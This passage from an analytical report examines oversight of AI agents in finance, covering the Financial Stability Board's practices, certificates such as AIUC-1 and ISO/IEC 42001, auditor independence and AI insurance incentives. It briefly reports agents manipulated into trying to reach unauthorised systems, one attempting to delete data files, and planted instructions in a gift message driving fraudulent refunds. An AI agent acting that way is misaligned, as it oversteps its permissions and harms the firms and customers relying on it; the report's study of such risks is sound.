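Suppose a bank buys an agent similar to the retailer's to refund disputed card fees. A $200 cap, with human approval above it, would fit the third step. The much stricter fourth step would require a person to release every payment, even for a $15 fee, which would remove much of the reason for having the agent. Since the practices are voluntary and proportionate to risk, the bank could reserve the fourth step for larger sums, but it should be able to explain why.

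The consultation report also recommends that banks investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, and that they assign people who didn't design an agent to monitor it.

The report bases independent review on the "three lines of defence" common in banking. The team that runs the fee agent would assess its risks, a separate risk department would challenge that assessment, and internal audit would provide independent assurance. Testers and auditors should be separate from developers and skilled enough to challenge them. They can come from the same company, although banks may use outside auditors for their suppliers or share the cost of one audit with other banks.

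Some banks already "certify" their own agents. According to the Financial Stability Board, this means the bank has reviewed an agent, approved it for use within defined boundaries and recorded that status in its inventory. The bank may know more than an outsider about how the agent is actually used, but its certificate isn't third-party certification, so anyone relying on a certificate for a bank's agent needs to know who issued it.

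The consultation report treats outside certificates as one source of information about suppliers. It names ISO/IEC 42001 and calls the required audit "a layer of independent validation". But it warns that current transparency tools are generally not tailored to finance and may not cover a bank's particular risks. If a bank can't get enough information from a supplier, it can run more tests before launch, restrict the AI to low-risk work or increase human oversight. If none of this reduces the risk enough, the bank may decide not to use the product.

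### The final version

The Board published its final report on October 15. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the report kept 12 voluntary practices and added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. In one of its case studies, a large life insurer ran its own tests and found that its agents could be manipulated into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. These findings are a good argument for testing agents directly as well as checking a supplier's certificate.

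Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) highlights advice that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. An auditor can test these triggers if the firm writes them down and makes them specific, such as "any refund above $200" rather than "unusual cases".

A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*, adds that the final version of the Financial Stability Board's practices recommends "least agency" and a unique identifier that distinguishes each agent from human users. The article describes least agency as the minimum permissions and access for a task, which is closer to what OWASP calls least privilege. It draws on an analysis by the law firm Skadden, which expects the nonbinding practices to shape supervisors' expectations because the Board's members include 71 authorities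 and central banks in 25 jurisdictions.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage the risks of their technology suppliers and to secure the right to audit those that support critical functions. DORA's detailed rules let firms use suppliers' certificates, but for critical functions they may not rely on certificates alone over time.

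### What AIUC concedes about certificates

Besides objecting to reasoning traces, AIUC asked the Board in July for three additions. It wanted independent challenge to extend to performance tests and evidence that controls work. It wanted people outside development and daily operations to review high-risk uses in the environment where they run. It also asked for a statement that provider-level certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled at the bank.

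For example, if the fee agent's supplier earned its certificate with a $200 cap and the bank raises the cap to $5,000, nobody has tested the bank's version.

The bank could close most of this gap by certifying its own deployment. But AIUC distinguishes certification, which shows that a system meets specified criteria, from assurance that the controls suit a particular use and work there. A certified deployment could still have the $5,000 cap, which may be far too high for card fees.

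AIUC could profit if banks buy such reviews, but it accepts that a bank's internal control staff can do the work if they are independent and skilled enough. It also advised the Board not to prescribe any particular certification framework.

### Proof, useful evidence or irrelevant?

| Regime | AIUC-1 certificate | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, hiring agent | Useful evidence on attacks and logs | Useful evidence on risk management and procedures | Its own conformity assessment and technical documentation |
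| AI Act, refund agent | Useful evidence that customers learn they are dealing with AI | Mostly irrelevant | A clear notice |
| GDPR | Useful evidence on security; irrelevant to whether the use of data is lawful | Useful evidence on responsibilities; irrelevant to whether the use of data is lawful | A legal basis, limits on data and a way to handle breaches and customers' requests |
| Financial supervision | Useful evidence, especially if it covers the bank's own deployment | Useful evidence when choosing a supplier | The bank's own tests, independent review and decision to use the agent |

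The underlying records matter more to a regulator than the certificate. After an address leak, for example, a data protection authority would learn little from a certificate dated six months earlier. A test report showing that the retailer had looked for this kind of leak, found one and fixed it would be much better evidence of care. A report could also hurt the retailer if it showed that testers had found the leak and nobody had fixed it.

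A certificate can prove that a company has met a contract requirement. If a shop's contract requires the retailer to hold a current AIUC-1 certificate for the refund agent, a valid certificate proves that the retailer has met that clause, but not that it has met a separate promise to keep shoppers' data secure.

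## How independent are the auditors, and what does insurance change?

Under ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, companies choose their auditors and pay for the audits. The schemes differ mainly in who can discipline an auditor that is too lenient. Outside bodies oversee ISO certifiers and SOC 2 auditors. AIUC oversees the AIUC-1 auditors itself, and it also arranges insurance for agents. AIUC argues that the insurance gives it an incentive to be honest, because losses on bad agents reduce its income. The strength of that incentive depends on how much AIUC would lose and which failures the policies cover.

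### Who oversees each examiner?

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements? | ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC |
| Who examines the company? | A certification body | An accounting firm | An auditor for the controls, AIUC for the technical tests |
| Who issues the result? | The certification body | The accounting firm | AIUC |
| Who oversees the examiner? | A national accreditation body | Licensing boards and the accounting profession | AIUC oversees the auditors |

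ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. According to *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) by ICAEW, a British accountants' body, these rules cover auditors' skills, independence, confidentiality and procedures. Accreditation bodies check certifiers against the rules clause by clause. NABCB, an Indian accreditation body, does this with its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which includes the rule that certifiers "shall not allow commercial, financial or other pressures to compromise impartiality". A certifier that refuses a certificate may still lose the client, but the rule gives the accreditation body grounds to act against a certifier that gives in to such pressure.

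SOC 2 auditors also face commercial pressure, even though the accounting profession oversees them. Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened SOC 2's credibility.

The best source on AIUC-1 is AIUC's own submission to the Financial Stability Board, which describes the outside auditors as "AIUC-1-accredited" and mentions no other accreditation body when it explains the scheme. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide by the AI security testing company Mindgard, also says that AIUC accredits the auditors, but it wrongly says that they perform the technical tests.

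Auditors' marketing can make the oversight of their work look stronger than it is. On its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page, BSI calls itself "triple accredited", but all three accreditations are for ISO/IEC 42001, not the AIUC certification. Schellman's ANAB accreditation is also for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't cover AIUC audits either, because it applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001. ICAEW warns that people sometimes mistake ISO/IEC 42006 for a standard for every kind of AI audit.

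### How AIUC's roles conflict

Zeltser's first two concerns would apply to most certificates. The company chooses which agent to certify and who audits it, so it may leave out its riskiest agent or prefer an auditor that asks few questions.

His main concern is specific to AIUC, which writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. He reports that the security researcher Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every step. Some of these conflicts are easy to see in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an undated interview with two of AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani:

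- **Fees.** Companies pay AIUC every year for certification. Kvist broadly confirmed a price range from five figures to six. If AIUC refuses the retailer a certificate, it may lose next year's fee.
- **Advice.** Dattani said AIUC had helped its smallest early customer to put safeguards in place and fix the problems that tests had found. AIUC then has to judge work that it helped to do. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers, bars them from selling such advice.
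- **The standard.** Companies that AIUC certifies help to revise AIUC-1. They know which safeguards work, but they also gain if a requirement that they can't meet stays optional.

AIUC's investors are another possible source of conflict. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Many companies build agents on Anthropic's models. This doesn't show that AIUC favours those agents, but a buyer comparing certificates should know about the investment.

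AIUC takes money from the companies it examines. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that most third-party audits of algorithms work this way. Their grade for who controls the auditor wouldn't change if the auditor also sold insurance, so a buyer has to consider that conflict of interest separately.

### Is AIUC like a credit rating agency?

Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which take fees from the companies whose debt they rate. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and has invested in AIUC, raised the same comparison with the founders. He thinks ratings became unreliable when issuers could threaten to switch to a more generous agency.

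That threat is weaker against AIUC because the retailer can't get an AIUC-1 certificate from anyone else if its refund agent fails AIUC's tests. The retailer can choose a more lenient auditor for the controls, but AIUC reviews the auditor's report before it issues the certificate. AIUC would face more pressure if another company launched an agent certificate with easier tests.

Without a rival, no second tester can show that the first one missed something. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's testers never think to plant instructions in a gift message, every certified customer-service agent could be vulnerable to that attack.

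Bad certificates may also be discovered sooner than bad ratings were. A bond can take years to default, while the retailer may notice fraudulent refunds within weeks. But the retailer has little reason to publicise the refunds, so the next buyer may never learn about them.

### How much does AIUC lose when a certified agent fails?

Kvist responds to the comparison by saying that Moody's, one of the rating agencies, had no direct financial stake in its ratings, whereas AIUC's insurance gives it "skin in the game". He points to Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products with funding from insurers that had to pay for the fires bad products caused.

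AIUC has less at stake than an insurer that pays claims. Dattani said AIUC would be a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers pay the claims. This arrangement is common, and Business Insurance's *Counterpart offering expanded AI coverage* describes a similar firm whose policies are backed by Aspen, Markel and others. According to Mindgard, AIUC earns commission on premiums, and part of that commission may depend on losses staying low. Dattani said AIUC would get much less or nothing after large losses.

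A simple model shows when this would make AIUC stricter. Suppose AIUC is deciding whether to pass a weak agent. If it considers only this year's income, refusing is worthwhile when:

s × ΔL > F

Insurance gives AIUC enough financial reason to refuse to certify a weak agent only if sΔL > F, where s is AIUC's share of the insurers' profit, ΔL is the extra insured loss it expects from the agent, and F is the certification fee it would lose by refusing. With an illustrative fee of $100,000 and share of 20%, the extra loss would have to exceed $500,000. If the company buys a certificate but no insurance, ΔL is zero, so insurance gives AIUC no reason to refuse.

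The model does not account for AIUC's future business. Kvist said that after large losses, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. That risk is probably a stronger deterrent than the lost commission, but it works only if the losses are large and insurers can trace them to weak tests.

AIUC's potential losses are also limited. If one certified agent causes a $50 million claim, AIUC might lose all its commission for the year, but the insurers would pay the claim. An insurer that risked its own capital would have more reason than AIUC to worry about rare disasters.

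### What might a policy leave out?

AIUC's income also depends on what the policies exclude, because it earns more when insurers pay fewer claims. Safer agents would reduce those payments and help the retailer's customers, but broader exclusions would only reduce the payments.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a US think tank, puts the limit on AIUC's insurance at $50 million per customer. Goldman writes that the insurance could cover the fallout if an agent leaks personal data or invents a policy. Whether a particular claim is covered depends on the contract's exact wording, so these public descriptions aren't enough to settle it.

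The insurer Chubb warns that policy wordings on AI losses vary considerably across the market. Its list of questions for brokers includes whether an exclusion for an "authorised instruction" could prevent payment. In the headphones fraud, the refund agent used genuine credentials and stayed below its limit, so an insurer might argue that the retailer had authorised the $190 refund. CSIS also reports advice to security chiefs that a policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions if it defines "user" as only employees and contractors.

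Even a covered loss may be too small to claim. If the retailer's policy had a $100,000 deductible, the retailer would bear all of the $60,000 that 400 customers could take with a shared gift message, and AIUC's commission wouldn't change.

A certificate could become more valuable as ordinary insurers exclude AI from their policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 US insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. According to Reinsurance News, AIUC says the cost and availability of its insurance depend directly on audit results. A company that can't get cover elsewhere would have a strong reason to fix its agent, provided the audit measures the right things.

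### Would claims reveal weak tests?

Insurance can improve AIUC's tests only if claims are frequent enough to show when the tests are failing. Suppose AIUC's partners insure 200 agents, and 2% of them lead to a claim each year. The insurers would expect four claims, but chance alone would produce eight or more in about 5% of years. If weaker tests doubled the true rate, there would still be a 45% chance of seven or fewer claims. AIUC could easily miss the problem for a year, during which it would revise the standard four times.

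AIUC would learn more from small losses, which are more frequent, but Dattani said companies often write them off without telling an insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report led by AIUC, calls for shared infrastructure, including for collecting incident data. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes highlights the report's finding that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in ordinary policies that weren't written for them.

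AIUC's founders want to use attack tests to make up for the lack of past insurance claims. Trout (2026) makes a similar case in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works at AIUC but did the research before he joined. He points out that nuclear insurers estimated risk fairly well even though stress-testing a nuclear plant is much more expensive than testing a live AI system. They estimated one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right, while a government report estimated one every 20,000.

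Attack tests are a sensible way to set an initial premium. But if AIUC uses the same tests for the certificate and the premium, a low premium isn't independent evidence that the agent is safe, because an attack that the testers missed would make both wrong.

Cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that insurers will make customers safer. According to CSIS, the researchers Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Trout replies that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some required safeguards, such as a second login step. He concedes that insurers sometimes spend money on lawyers to limit liability instead of on preventing harm.

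Trout argues that insurance reduces harm mainly when companies have too little reason to be careful on their own. The retailer already has a good reason to prevent wrong refunds, because it loses the money. Insuring that loss could make it less careful (moral hazard). But customers bear much of the harm from an address leak, so an insurer that had to pay for leaks might demand tighter database permissions than the retailer would choose.

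One faulty model could also affect many policies at once. If 40 insured companies use agents built on the same model and one new attack costs each company $2 million, the insurers owe $80 million in total. CSIS argues that such linked losses defeat the usual method of spreading risk over unrelated customers. AIUC would learn a great deal about its tests from such an attack, but only after the damage had occurred.

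### What do outside auditors change?

BSI, Schellman and Sensiba have reputations and other business to protect, so they have good reason not to approve a control they know is missing. Schellman refuses to advise the companies it assesses, which removes one conflict of interest. Another remains, despite its claim to have none, because it wants those companies to hire it again next year.

New auditing firms reduce AIUC's control over only part of the process, because AIUC still controls the standard, the technical tests and the final decision. An auditor that doubts the quality of AIUC's tests has little reason to complain publicly, because it needs AIUC's accreditation to stay in the business. As more firms enter, companies also have more chances to find a lenient auditor.

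The AICPA's combined offering with AIUC could change more, but only if the accountant's opinion covers AIUC's tests. An accountant outside AIUC would then have a professional duty to look for weaknesses in those tests. However, the AICPA wants the offering to succeed, so it isn't a neutral supervisor.

AIUC could go further by seeking outside accreditation as a product certifier under ISO/IEC 17065, which includes rules on impartiality. It could also adopt safeguards from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies. These safeguards include a public register of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to audited companies, and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits.

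LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers of the most advanced AI to buy liability insurance, so that insurers stake their own capital on the risk assessment. This resembles AIUC's argument, but the incentive would be stronger because every such developer would need insurance and the insurer would pay for its own mistakes.

### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

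The British government has chosen to raise the quality of individual auditors before it accredits firms. In September 2025 its technology department, DSIT, published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which considers three ways to raise quality. The law firm Burges Salmon lists them as professional certification or registration for individuals, certification of assurance processes, and accreditation of assurance firms. Another law firm, Wiggin (2025), quotes the government's explanation for starting with individuals, which is that the market is still too young for general requirements on firms.

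BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs a consortium that it says will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and identify the information that assurance providers need. The plan also includes an innovation fund, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026).

A profession could help with AIUC-1's conflicts of interest if it could discipline its members. A tester under pressure to pass the refund agent could then refuse by citing a code that other employers also respect. But a voluntary code doesn't penalize members who break it, and the plan doesn't change who pays the tester. The work on access to information may help sooner, because even an honest tester can miss a serious weakness if the retailer won't show them the agent's permissions.

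### What should AIUC and its customers disclose?

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that any assurance framework should be open about its scope, conflicts of interest, test methods, findings and limitations. Buyers could hold AIUC to this by asking for the following.

| Disclosure | What a buyer could learn |
|---|---|
| Number of companies that applied, failed, withdrew or lost a certificate | Whether AIUC ever refuses anyone |
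| Test methods and first-round results | Whether testers tried planted text, and how often it worked before the fixes |
| Exact scope | Whether the certificate covers the refund agent, its current model and its $200 limit |
| Fees, advice and investments | Whether AIUC helped to build the safeguards that it tested |
| Share of certified agents with insurance, and AIUC's share of the losses | How often a bad certificate would cost AIUC money |
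| Policy wording, claims and refused claims | Which failures the insurers pay for |

The term "failed audit" needs a careful definition because companies can fix problems and try again. AIUC could truthfully report no failures even if half of all agents failed the first round. Mindgard reports that AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for an agent that fails a quarterly test. A shop that relies on the retailer's certificate should therefore require the retailer to report a failed test within a few days.

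Loss data would be the best test of AIUC's argument, provided it includes losses below the deductible. If certified agents lost less money than similar uncertified ones, that would be good evidence for the certificate, though careful companies may be more likely to seek one. Comparing agents' losses before and after certification would help separate the two explanations. AIUC could publish the totals without naming any customer.
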